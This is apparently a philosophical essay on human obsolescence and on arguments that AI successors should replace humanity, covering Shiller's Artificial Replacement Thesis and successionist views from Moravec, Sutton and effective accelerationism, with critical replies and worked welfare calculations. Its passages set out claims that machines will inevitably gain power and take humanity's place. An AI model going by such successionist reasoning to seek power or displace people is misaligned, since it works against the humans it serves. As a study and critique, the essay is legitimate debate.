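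Sparrow's deepest concern is that if each generation were an improved version of the last, people would start to treat human life as having a single purpose and rank everyone by how well they served it. Even a perfectly happy person would, in this respect, have become like a manufactured product. Sparrow uses this argument to support Habermas's worry about designed children. He admits that his predictions about how people would feel are speculative, and he doesn't claim that the disadvantages of enhancement outweigh its benefits.

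Zuk, Kostick and Lázaro-Muñoz (2019), in *Could Genetic Enhancement Really Lead to Obsolescence?*, question whether people would become obsolete when their modifications do. *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, Danaher's reply in the same journal, goes further and recommends accepting obsolescence. Danaher considers AI and robots a much nearer threat than gene editing. He argues that being obsolete devalues a life only if people value lives for what they produce, and that there are better ways to value them. He adds that enhancement doesn't have to aim at productivity, since people could try to become more playful or more attentive to the present.

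Danaher's second point is right about what a life is worth, but it is less reassuring about how people will treat one another. Sparrow fears that enhancement would encourage people to value lives by output, and Danaher answers that obsolescence gives them good reason to stop. But people don't always do what they have good reason to do, and employers would presumably go on hiring whoever was most productive.

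His first point implies, though he doesn't say so, that Sparrow's concern about products applies poorly to AI. When an improved oven outperforms the baker, she doesn't become an earlier model of the oven. She would be in the position of yesterday's child only if people came to think of machines as the next version of humanity.

### Lost pay and lost roles

Studies of unemployment give some idea of what people lose besides money when they lose work. In 2009 Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined 237 studies that compared people at one time and 87 that followed them over time. About 34 percent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 percent of those in work. The difference was larger in countries with weak unemployment protection, so money, or fear of losing it, explains part of the gap.

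An experiment published in 2022 by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the effects of work from those of pay. They randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to three groups. One group received paid work, another received the same amount of money without working, and the third received neither. Paid work improved well-being substantially more than money alone. Of the workers, 66 percent were willing to continue without pay.

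The experiment with refugees is good evidence that a job can be worth more than its wages, even to very poor people. But the refugees had little else to do, and the experiment can't show whether they valued contributing, having a routine, or getting out of the house. People without work in a rich society could still have a routine and plenty of company.

The effects also depend on what researchers measure. In a 2010 German study, Andreas Knabe and colleagues asked employed and unemployed people how they had felt during each activity of the previous day. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and felt sadder during similar activities. But while others were at work, they did things that were more enjoyable than work, and over the whole day the two groups felt about equally good. Someone who thinks that only feelings matter would find little harm here, but the lower life satisfaction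 of the unemployed suggests that they thought something was missing.

Research on retirement suggests why unemployment might make people less satisfied with their lives. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) used a long-running German survey to follow people who retired. Those who went straight from a job into retirement were about as satisfied with their lives afterwards as before. Those who had been unemployed became considerably more satisfied, though they had no job before or after. The researchers attribute this to society expecting unemployed people, but not pensioners, to be working.

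Retirement can be a relief. Hugo Westerlund and colleagues (2010) followed 14,104 employees of the French national gas and electricity company from seven years before retirement to seven years after. Between the year before retirement and the year after it, the odds of depressive symptoms fell by about 40 percent and the odds of mental fatigue by about 80 percent. These people had secure jobs and good pensions, so their situation was close to the comfort that optimists imagine. But when Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis (2010) compared the United States, England and eleven other European countries, they found that early retirement appeared to worsen memory among people in their early sixties.

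If unemployment hurts people largely because they are ashamed of not working, it might hurt less once nobody worked. Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployment hurt people in Britain less when more of those around them were also unemployed. Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930, gives reason to doubt that this would be enough. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied its 478 families and found that almost everyone had lost their work together. People had far more time to read, but loans from the village library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though it had stopped charging. The villagers were also very poor, and the library figures don't show how much of the fall was due to poverty and how much to having nothing to do.

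### Chess and Go after defeat

Chess players have long lived with machines that play better than they do. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs that can beat any human now run on an ordinary phone. People haven't lost interest in the game. The website Chess.com announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022, though many members rarely play, and a pandemic and a television series had both helped it grow. Far fewer people watch tournaments between computers than tournaments between humans, even though the computers play much better.

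Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) found that professional Go players made better decisions after AlphaGo's victories. The players also tried new moves more often, and these were more likely than before to be good. The study covered more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the researchers used a Go program stronger than any human to estimate how much better or worse the player's chances would have been after other moves.

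This is the best evidence that people can go on developing a skill after machines surpass them, and it makes Lee Sedol's despair look less inevitable. But the study measured how well professionals played, and a player can improve without enjoying the game more. It also doesn't show how many people gave up. Machines have created another problem for players, because someone with a hidden phone can now beat a champion. Tournaments and websites have to look for cheats, since people admire a brilliant move only if they believe the player found it.

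Chess and Go were especially well placed to survive machines that play better than people. Spectators had always paid to watch people struggle, and nobody needed a game to reach the right result. Surgical patients, by contrast, care about the result, so they will want a machine to operate if it is safer.

### How far displacement has gone

No Go professional, unemployed person or pensioner has been obsolete in every field. A Go professional can still teach, or become a good accountant. Unemployed people are usually poor and live among others who have jobs, so their experience may exaggerate how bad comfortable obsolescence would be. Pensioners' experience probably understates it, because they can look back on decades of being useful and can still help raise their grandchildren. Nobody has studied people who grew up knowing that no one would ever need anything they could learn to do.

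In 2026, machines are still a long way from doing everything better than people, but displacement has moved quickly in one of the most affected fields. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

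In an independent test with a less favourable outcome, Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original researchers rejected both results.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that they had found no widespread displacement in the American labour market, but that among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. If AI is the cause, people just starting their careers are the first to lose out. An accountant who loses her job at 55 has already had a career and may enjoy her retirement, but a graduate whom nobody hires has not had one and may never find out whether she would have been good at the work.

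## Would it be right to make way for artificial beings with better lives?

Anyone who asks whether an obsolete baker could still live well assumes that people should continue to exist. In his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that once engineers can build artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives, humanity should die out and leave its resources to them. His reason was that their lives would be better for them than human lives are for humans, regardless of how useful they would be.

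### The argument and its limits

The argument has four premises.

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way they wish.
2. It will be comparatively easy to keep human vices and weaknesses out of these minds.
3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
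4. Replacing humans with such beings would greatly improve the well-being of future generations, at a comparatively low cost to people now alive.

Shiller concludes that people should engineer the extinction of their own species, and calls this the *Artificial Replacement Thesis*.

The first premise covers consciousness, happiness, friendship, creativity and whatever free will humans have. Artificial beings could fall in love or write novels full of self-doubt. Shiller admits he can't properly defend the claim that they could be conscious.

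To support the second premise, Shiller points out that evolution favoured traits that helped people's ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As a result, people age, want things they can't have, and treat one another cruelly. Engineers could leave all this out of artificial beings. But he was writing before companies began training chatbots on vast amounts of human text, and minds that learn from human records may pick up human vices.

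The last premise is partly about limited resources such as land, energy and raw materials. Shiller expects artificial beings to turn these into well-being more efficiently than humans, who need farmland and living space. If so, every human born uses resources that could have supported a better life.

The thesis is milder than it sounds. Shiller would not force extinction on people, ask anyone to commit suicide, or stop anyone from having children. One generation could have artificial successors instead of children, or each generation could be much smaller than the one before. He says the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether humanity has a duty to replace itself, and claims only that it would be the "good and decent thing" to do.

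Shiller says in a footnote that he considers it about as plausible that people should also end all animal life on Earth, since wild animals suffer a great deal and use resources that could support better lives. Many readers will take this as a sign that the argument has gone wrong. Shiller allows for that reaction and says that anyone who can't accept the conclusion should work out which premise to reject.

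### The non-identity problem

The third premise, which Shiller calls the *Future Beneficence Principle*, applies even when a choice changes who will exist. He needs that clause because of a puzzle Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Suppose a government can burn cheap coal or pay more for a clean fuel. Coal will make people today a little richer but leave a much poorer world in 200 years. The decision will also affect where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive. A couple who conceive a month later have a different child. If the government chooses coal, hardly anybody alive in 200 years would have existed had it chosen the clean fuel.

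On the comparative account of harm, burning coal harms a person if it makes her life go worse than it would have gone with clean energy. But if she would never have been born under the clean policy, there is no other life to compare hers with. As long as her life is worth living, she can't complain that coal made it worse. The *non-identity problem* is that burning coal seems to harm nobody, yet most people still think it is wrong.

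Shiller doesn't try to solve it. He assumes readers will condemn the coal policy and so will accept what he calls the *Future Nonmaleficence Principle*: people should not improve their own lives if doing so makes the lives of future generations worse by a far greater amount, whoever those generations turn out to be. He then argues that anyone who accepts this principle has no good reason to reject the Future Beneficence Principle.

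The distinction between making the future worse and merely missing an opportunity to make it better does not excuse refusing to build the artificial beings if the choice determines who will exist. In that case, nobody in the polluted future has a lower level of well-being than she would have had, so the rule against lowering well-being can only mean that people should not choose a future with less of it when they could have one with more. On that reading, refusing to build the artificial beings breaks the same rule as burning the coal. Shiller adds that most large policies do some harm in the far future, so almost all of them would be wrong if benefits to future people could never make up for harms to them.

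Shiller is right that benefits to future people must count for something, but it doesn't follow that they count as much as harms. One could hold that each generation owes its successors a decent life and beyond that may do as it likes. On this view, the coal policy would be wrong because it leaves people without enough, and having human children would be permissible because most human lives are good enough. This view has an awkward consequence too. It would let people spoil a wonderful future for a small gain, as long as they left a decent one.

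What would happen by default also matters. Shiller doubts that anyone can identify a normal course of history from which a choice departs, because the future depends so heavily on what people choose. That doubt is reasonable about energy policy. But people have always had children without any plan for the species, and engineering an extinction would depart from that pattern.

### Choosing the best child

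Shiller compares his reasoning with the *Principle of Procreative Beneficence*, which the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed in 2001. Under this principle, prospective parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Savulescu was thinking of medical choices in reproduction. For example, if a couple learned that one of their two embryos carried a gene for severe asthma, and the embryos were otherwise alike, then on his principle they should implant the other.

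Shiller extends this to artificial children. He argues that parents should choose an artificial child over a biological one if the artificial child would have a better life, and that what the child is made of is morally irrelevant. He relies on his own principle rather than Savulescu's mainly because Savulescu's covers only one generation. If artificial beings could sustain a utopia forever, the benefits would accumulate with each generation, and the reason to create them would be much stronger.

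The comparison is weaker than it looks. The couple with two embryos want a child and will get one either way, so the principle requires very little sacrifice from them. Shiller asks people to accept a different relationship altogether. An artificial mind that a company designs and runs may not be anyone's child, however good its life is. Some people might love an artificial child as their own, and the extension would work for them. For others, giving up children would be a large sacrifice, and the Future Beneficence Principle requires only comparatively small ones.

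The principle also seems to have no stopping point. If the successors could one day build beings with better lives than their own, they would have the same reason to step aside, and so would the beings after them. Shiller could accept this, but people would then be making way for a series of temporary successors.

### Three objections and Shiller's replies

The first objection is that imperfection improves human lives. Someone who immediately got whatever she wanted might be happy, but she would never have overcome anything. Shiller agrees that obstacles can make a life better, but replies that engineers could include them. Artificial beings could face a risk of failure if that is good for people, and they could be mortal if it is good to die eventually. He finds it hard to believe that humans happen to have exactly the right amount of misery. Nobody feels lucky to be prone to cancer, and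 parents don't teach their children to waste money so that they will value financial security more later.

This argument resembles Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks present human lives are ideal, but less effective against someone who thinks they are good enough.

The second objection is that technology could improve humans instead, which is what most transhumanists want. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair human bodies, which were not designed for repair. Traits arise from complicated interactions between genes and environment, so removing one fault may cause another. Even perfected humans would need food and space.

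He may be right about the engineering, but he doesn't consider Bostrom and Ord's point that enhancement could benefit people who already exist. A woman of 50 gains nothing from a utopia of artificial beings that arises after her death, while a treatment for ageing might give her several more decades.

The third objection is that humans, like gorillas and blue whales, add to the world's diversity and are worth preserving for that reason. Shiller gives several replies. Artificial beings could differ from one another far more than humans do. Humans have badly damaged natural diversity, and a more efficient population could return much of the Earth to nature. It may also be unfair to create beings with worse lives just to add variety. Finally, if the human species does have value, a "token number" of humans in small communities could keep it going.

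If some humans may stay, as that last reply allows, the argument no longer requires extinction, and the dispute becomes about how humans and artificial beings should share resources. Shiller insists that the number of humans should be trivial, but whether it should be depends entirely on how scarce resources turn out to be. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, would reject both the thesis and the idea of keeping only a token number of humans, because they hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that people should preserve them from extinction.

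### What if only effects on particular people count?

A person-affecting view removes Shiller's reason for replacement. If humanity declines to build the artificial beings, they never exist, so the decision is not worse for them, however good their lives would have been. Nor is it worse for the humans who are born instead.

But the same view also removes an obvious objection to replacement, because human children who are never conceived are not worse off. Only the effects on people alive during the change then matter. If the last generation would miss having grandchildren, replacement is worse for them and nobody gains enough to make up for it. If they would be just as happy without grandchildren, there is nothing wrong, on this view, with the end of the species.

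This is a serious drawback to escaping Shiller's conclusion, because someone who holds the view can't easily explain what is wrong with the coal policy. The view's implication for miserable lives is even harder to accept. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, points out that coming into existence can't be worse for someone than never existing. So the strict view gives no reason, apart from effects on others, to avoid creating a being whose whole life would be agony. It would let a company create billions of suffering programs as long as this wasn't bad for anyone else.

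One can also hold that it is bad to create miserable beings but not good to create happy ones. This explains why it would be wrong to create the suffering programs, and still gives Shiller no reason for replacing humans. But the difference is hard to explain. As the philosopher Peter Singer has asked, if it is bad to bring a miserable being into the world, why isn't it good to bring in a happy one?

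### McMahan on replacing persons

Jeff McMahan's paper is mainly about killing. Singer had argued that animals that are not self-aware are *replaceable*, meaning that it can be permissible to kill one painlessly if this allows another animal that is at least as happy to exist. He denied that persons are replaceable, because a person wants to go on living and her death frustrates that desire.

The legal philosopher Herbert Hart objected that if only the satisfaction of desires matters, a new person with equally strong desires could make up for the loss of the old one. Singer answered that a new desire is like a debt, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. People don't make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water.

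McMahan thinks the debt theory is true of thirst but not of desires that give people a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a daughter grow up. If every desire were merely a debt, a life could at best break even, and any unsatisfied desire would leave it worse than that, so nobody's life would be worth starting. At least if a good life consists in satisfied desires, the theory would block Shiller's argument, since a happy artificial being would add nothing to the world. But it would also rule out ordinary parenthood for the same reason.

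McMahan also shows that the non-identity problem supports less than Singer thought. Parfit judged that the reason to create someone who would live to 80, instead of a different person who would live to 60, is as strong as the reason to save a 60-year-old who would then live to 80. Neither choice affects how many people ever exist. Saving a 20-year-old who would then live to 80 provides 60 years of life, as does creating an additional person who would live to 60, but McMahan finds it hard to believe that the reasons for doing each are equally strong. The choice between these two does affect how many people ever exist, and Parfit never claimed that his judgment applied to such choices.

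This distinction matters for Shiller because his proposal comes in both forms. If ten billion artificial beings take the place of ten billion humans who would otherwise have been born, the numbers are equal, so Parfit's judgment applies directly. If a hundred billion take their place, ninety billion of them are extra, and Shiller must also claim that there is a reason to create additional happy beings.

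McMahan accepts that claim but denies that the reason is as strong as the reason to benefit someone who already has an interest in the outcome. This difference in strength doesn't fully protect persons, because enough happy newcomers could still outweigh one person's interest in living. He therefore adds *deontological constraints*, moral limits on what one may do to people even to bring about a better result. The most important is the rule against killing anyone who has not made themselves liable to be killed.

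These constraints don't protect humans from Shiller's proposal, which involves no killing. But the priority for people who already exist still applies, so any serious loss to the last human generation would count for more than an equal gain to beings who don't exist yet. McMahan's view therefore permits peaceful replacement in principle but makes it considerably harder to justify.

### A worked example

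Suppose the Earth can support ten billion humans, each with a welfare score of 60, where zero is a life not worth having for its own sake. Their total welfare is 600 billion. The same resources could instead support a hundred billion artificial beings, each with a score of 90, for a total of 9,000 billion. If more welfare is always better, replacing the humans is by far the better outcome.

But the successors might not be conscious, in which case nothing would be good or bad for them and their total would be zero. Let p be the probability that they are conscious. Replacement has the higher expected total when

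p × 9,000 > 600,

which means when p is more than about 6.7 percent. If the resources support only ten billion artificial beings, their total is 900 billion and p has to be more than about 67 percent.

The conclusion depends far more on how many successors there are than on how happy each one is. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report of expert forecasts by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, suggests as a reasonable working assumption that digital minds will start out about as energy-efficient as humans at producing consciousness and improve over time. On that assumption, the first successors would roughly equal humans in number. The report also raises the possibility that welfare varies only within narrow limits, so that no individual could be much better off than a typical human.

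The calculation adds up welfare, takes no special account of risk, and gives present people no weight. Changing any of these assumptions moves the threshold.

| How to compare the outcomes | 100 billion successors | 10 billion successors |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 6.7% | 67% |
| Average welfare | 67% | 67% |
| Total welfare, with caution about risk | 26% | 82% |
| Total welfare, with extra weight for present people | 12% | no probability is high enough |

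If only total welfare counts, a hundred billion beings with a score of 7 would be better than ten billion humans with a score of 60, because the total would be 700 billion instead of 600 billion. Parfit called a more extreme version the *Repugnant Conclusion*. Robert Nozick made a related objection with his *utility monster*, a creature that gets so much happiness out of every resource that, by this reasoning, everyone else ought to starve to feed it. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2017) suggests that anyone who wants to add up welfare but resist such conclusions has to draw a line between normal and extreme cases. The end of the human species would seem to be an extreme case.

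Shiller says the reason to improve the future may be to make whoever exists as well off as possible, rather than to increase total well-being. Someone who cares about average well-being compares 60 with 90 however many beings there are, so the threshold is always 67 percent if a world without conscious beings counts as zero.

The calculation is neutral about risk. If p is 8 percent, the expected total from a hundred billion successors is 720 billion, which is more than 600 billion, so the calculation favours replacement despite a 92 percent chance of leaving a world in which nobody ever feels anything again. Critics find it reckless to accept that chance for a higher expected total. A more careful method compares the square roots of the totals, which makes very large gains count for less. The threshold then rises to 26 percent, or to 82 percent if there are only as many successors as humans.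 The choice of square roots is arbitrary, and a more cautious rule would push the threshold higher still.

The successors might also be conscious and unhappy. If conscious successors had a one in ten chance of scoring −90 instead of 90, their expected score would be 72, and the thresholds in the original calculation would rise to about 8 percent and 83 percent.

*No weight for present people.* Suppose the last ten billion humans would each lose 5 points because they have no children or grandchildren, and their losses count ten times as much as gains to beings who don't exist yet. That adds 500 billion points to the human side. The larger population of successors would then need a 12 percent chance of being conscious to justify replacement. The smaller one couldn't justify it even if its members were certainly conscious, because its total would be 900 billion points against 1,100 billion for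 humans. But this loss occurs only once, so if the successors would go on for ten generations, the thresholds fall to about 7 percent for the larger population and 72 percent for the smaller. This supports Shiller's decision to look beyond the next generation.

In *Eigenism*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) questions a different part of the calculation. He thinks a rational agent should multiply each being's well-being by how closely that being is connected to the agent, through memories, relationships and other features of the agent's identity, and then add up the results. Utilitarians give every being a weight of 1, and Hendrycks notes that an AI with that view would be willing to let any slightly happier system replace it. In the example, the weight has the same effect as a probability. If a human gives other humans a weight of 1 and the successors a weight of c, replacement comes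 out ahead only when p × c is more than 6.7 percent. With p at 25 percent and c at one fifth, p × c is only 5 percent, so replacement does not come out ahead.

Any such weight needs a justification, because a racist could use the same formula with his own weights. Hendrycks bases his weights on actual connections, so successors who had grown up among humans and remembered them would count for more than strangers.

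### Could the successors be conscious?

Shiller's first premise is about what engineers will be able to build, so the evidence about today's AI is only indirectly relevant. But that evidence does show how hard it will be to say whether p is above 6.7 percent or 67 percent.

The usual argument that machines could be conscious starts from the gradual replacement of neurons that Max More imagined. Stephen Law, an Oxford philosopher, argues in NDTV's *Could Machines Become Conscious?* that if each artificial device did exactly what the original neuron had done, you would keep talking and behaving as before, and he sees no reason why your consciousness should fade. This conclusion calls for some caution, because the devices would make you say you had noticed nothing even if your experience were fading. The argument also concerns a copy of a brain, so a successor with a very different design would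 need a separate argument.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position: Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, take the opposite side. They imagine a single plug that can power either an AI begging for its life or the incubator of a baby born at 36 weeks. They would unplug the AI, because they believe that only living bodies, which constantly maintain themselves, can have experiences. So for them p is zero for any computer, however well it talks. They base this on *idealism*, the theory that experience is more fundamental than matter, which many philosophers reject. But one can doubt that computers feel anything without being an idealist. According to Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness is unlikely to come from computation, while the philosopher David Chalmers believes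 that AI could be conscious in principle and sees a small chance that current systems already are.

If life is necessary, engineers might one day build artificial organisms instead. Shiller's argument could then apply to them, but they would presumably need food and space, so they would lack much of the efficiency that makes the large population possible.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) have since estimated the probability that existing AI systems are conscious. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* combines 13 perspectives on consciousness with 206 indicators, such as whether a system has a representation of itself or consists of carbon-based molecules. Experts judged how likely language models from 2024 were to have most of these properties. Starting from a probability of one in six, the model gave a median of 8 percent for the language models, compared with about 50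 percent for chickens, 85 percent for humans and 0.6 percent for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

The 8 percent figure is just above the lower threshold, but Shiller and colleagues say it would be a mistake to conclude that the language models had an 8 percent chance of being conscious, because the result depends heavily on the starting probability, which they chose for ease of illustration. They are more confident that the evidence counts against consciousness. The evidence was about 0.43 times as likely if the models were conscious as if they were not. Applying that ratio to a starting probability of 5 percent gives about 2 percent, while a starting probability of 50 percent gives about 30 percent. So two people could agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether today's language models pass the lower threshold.

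*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) found an even larger spread. Its framework allows for disagreement about which level of description matters for consciousness. Under a reading of the evidence favourable to language models, changing only the weight given to each level lowered the probability of consciousness from 79 percent to 10 percent. A probability of 79 percent would pass both thresholds, while 10 percent would pass only the lower one.

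Cameron Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, argues that it is no longer reasonable to dismiss the possibility that the most advanced systems are conscious. Most experts have put the chance for current systems very low but expect it to rise. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher estimated a 1 percent chance that AI with subjective experience already existed in 2024, a 25 percent chance that it would exist by 2034, and a 70 percent chance that it would by 2100. We can't simply use these figures for p, because the researchers were estimating whether *any* conscious AI would exist, and such an AI could be very different from the hundred billion beings who inherited the Earth.

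The uncertainty is a reason to wait, even for someone who cares only about total welfare. Suppose p is 20 percent and the larger population is possible. Replacing humanity now gives an expected 1,800 billion per generation. If people wait one generation and learn the answer, they get only 600 billion in that generation. They can then choose replacement if the successors are conscious and keep humanity going if they are not, for an expected 0.2 × 9,000 + 0.8 × 600 = 2,280 billion per generation. Over four or more generations, waiting has the higher expected total.

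This assumes that someone will eventually find the answer. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel claims in his book *AI and Consciousness* that experts do not know whether advanced AI will be conscious, and that society will not find out. If he is right, delay alone would not help, and humanity would have to make an irreversible choice without ever learning whether it was a mistake.

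## Does the direction of evolution give humans a reason to step aside?

Shiller's case for replacement depends on the successors having better lives than humans, which may be impossible to confirm. Other successionists appeal to history instead. They see humanity as one stage in a much older process, and they think holding up the next stage would be futile or selfish.

### Mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an influential version of this view in his book *Mind Children* (1988). People inherit both genes and a culture of languages, tools and ideas. Culture changes much faster than genes, but so far it has needed human bodies to carry it. Moravec expected machines to carry culture instead, and then to develop it further without biology. This didn't alarm him because he thought of the machines as humanity's children, "ourselves in more potent form",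 a phrase the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025).

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he described four stages of the universe: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed minds. In his account, living things only replicate, so parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Designers who understand a mind can change it deliberately, and the minds they design can design others. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton called this transition the inevitable next big step in the development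 of the universe. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he thinks superintelligent agents are several decades away but will be an "unalloyed good".

The contrast between replication and design doesn't fit today's AI very well. Engineers choose how to train a system but understand little of what goes on inside it. In that respect they are more like parents than Sutton suggests.

Sutton also thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether you would want a button that turned off your child whenever she did something wrong. This is a good point if AIs can be harmed, but being someone's child doesn't include a right to take their place. Children usually grow up and become independent while their parents go on living. A culture's survival doesn't keep the people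 who made it alive, though it can be some comfort, as a grandmother's recipes are to her family after she dies.

Moravec and Sutton differ in many details, but their arguments, and others like them, have roughly this form:

1. There is a long trend towards greater intelligence.
2. The trend will continue, and will lead from humans to machines.
3. What the trend produces is better than what came before.
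4. People should help to bring about what is better, or at least not resist it.
5. So people should help machines to take humanity's place, or at least not resist them.

### Does life tend towards intelligence?

The cleverest animals alive today are much cleverer than any that lived 500 million years ago. But most living things are still bacteria, which have thrived without a brain for more than three billion years. Some animals even lose nervous tissue they once needed. A young sea squirt swims with a simple brain, then attaches itself to a rock and breaks down most of that brain.

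The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that life can become more complex without having any tendency to do so. Imagine a thousand people standing with their backs to a wall. Before each step they toss a coin, and go forwards on heads and back on tails, except that anyone at the wall has to go forwards. After 100 steps the average person will be about eight steps from the wall, and about a dozen will be more than 25 steps away, though nothing pulled them forwards. Life also started near a lower limit, because nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live on its own, so as it spread, some of it was bound to become more complex.

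Gould may have underestimated how often intelligence helps animals survive, and large brains have evolved separately in apes, whales and crows. Still, a few large-brained lineages are weak evidence that evolution as a whole has a direction.

The physicist Guillaume Verdon thinks physics gives evolution a direction. Under the name Beff Jezos, he helped found *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter with a steady supply of energy may rearrange itself to absorb more. They claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into more entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to do any). On this view, organisms replicate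 because more of them use up energy faster, and intelligence helps them find it. They see capitalism as a larger intelligence that helps a whole civilisation find and use energy. Machines could do this among the stars, so e/acc's founders think that speeding up their development follows the "will of the universe".

The word "exponentially" comes from a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. It compares how likely a process is with how likely the same process is to run backwards. If the process produces an amount of entropy ω, measured in suitable units, then

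P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^ω.

When ω is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. For a drop of ink spreading through a glass of water, ω is so large that nobody will ever see the drop re-form. But the theorem only compares a process with its own reverse, and a future with machines is not the reverse of a future with humans. England's extension of the theorem does compare different outcomes, but their chances also depend on how easily matter can reach each one. There is no general rule that the outcome that uses up the most energy is the most likely. A forest fire uses up free energy much faster than a forest does, but most forests are not burning at any given time.

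*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also relies on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half the plants in a field leave one seedling each, the other half leave three, and seedlings take after their parents. The average is two. In the next generation, three-quarters of the plants are the prolific kind, and the average rises to 2.5. Once every plant is prolific, the average stops rising. This is a reasonable argument for letting many companies try different things. But fitness here only means leaving descendants, so the fittest plants may be weeds. And if variety is what matters, being so relaxed about losing humans is odd, since a world with both humans and machines would presumably have more variety than one with only machines.

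Computers are indeed progressing rapidly, but this trend reflects what people pay for and work on. It can be explained without a law of the universe, and people could decide to change it.

### Is succession inevitable?

Sutton says they could not, at least in the long run, and gives four reasons. No government or organisation represents humanity as a whole, and people don't agree about how to run the world. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level. And over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. Patel accepts all four.

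People have sometimes held back a technology without a world government. In 1987 rival countries signed the Montreal Protocol and began to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody is known to have cloned a human baby since. AI is harder to hold back because it promises far more money and military power, so a country that held back alone would give up a great deal. These examples suggest that people could delay AI for years or decades, but not that they could hold it back forever.

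Sutton's claim that intelligence brings power is more convincing between species than within one. Chimpanzees now survive largely where humans let them. But among humans, brilliant physicists rarely run countries, and a newborn baby can lead its parents to rearrange their lives around its needs.

His conclusion is also broader than it sounds, because he predicts that either AI or humans augmented by AI will succeed today's humans. Augmentation would transform humanity, which most transhumanists want anyway. So even if all four of his reasons are sound, humanity need not end.

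Even if replacement were inevitable, it wouldn't follow that people should help bring it about. Everyone alive today will die, but that doesn't give doctors a reason to hasten their patients' deaths. If an outcome will happen whatever anyone does, helping it along is as pointless as resisting it. People can usually still affect when it happens and what form it takes, and those may matter most. Kulveit quotes a claim by three AI entrepreneurs, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. That choice would still be important, because a delay of 50 years would let most adults now alive live out their lives, and a different builder might build a different kind of machine.

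Kulveit also notices that successionists often defend the modest claim that *some* form of succession might one day be desirable. They then rely on a claim that is much harder to accept, that whatever succession happens if nobody intervenes will be good.

Sutton himself says some possible outcomes are bad. He told Patel that change should be voluntary, calling this "a very important point". But he also warned people against feeling entitled to a good future just because they were here first, and thought it rather aggressive to insist that the future go the way they want. He advised them to concentrate on more local goals, such as those involving their families.

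These views are hard to reconcile. If change has to be voluntary, people must be able to refuse it, so succession is not inevitable unless everyone eventually agrees to it. Wanting your grandchildren to have somewhere to live is also a goal centered on your own family. And if most people choose not to steer the future, the companies building AI will continue to steer it.

Sutton replies that most people have never had much influence over the atom bomb or the state, and that the present situation is "pretty bad" anyway. Patel answers that many Russians could have said the same about the tsar, but that they should have asked what kind of change they would get before supporting the Bolsheviks.

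### More capable or more valuable?

Sutton has also asked why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter than they are. A further question is whether the less intelligent should accept being displaced.

If more capable beings should replace less capable ones, it is hard to see why the rule wouldn't apply among humans. A family of gifted engineers could take over the house of their less capable neighbours, who would have no grounds for complaint. Most people think the enormous gap in ability between an adult and a newborn gives the adult more duties, rather than a right to take what the newborn has. This counts against defending the rule on the grounds that the gap between humans and superintelligent machines will be far larger than any gap among humans.

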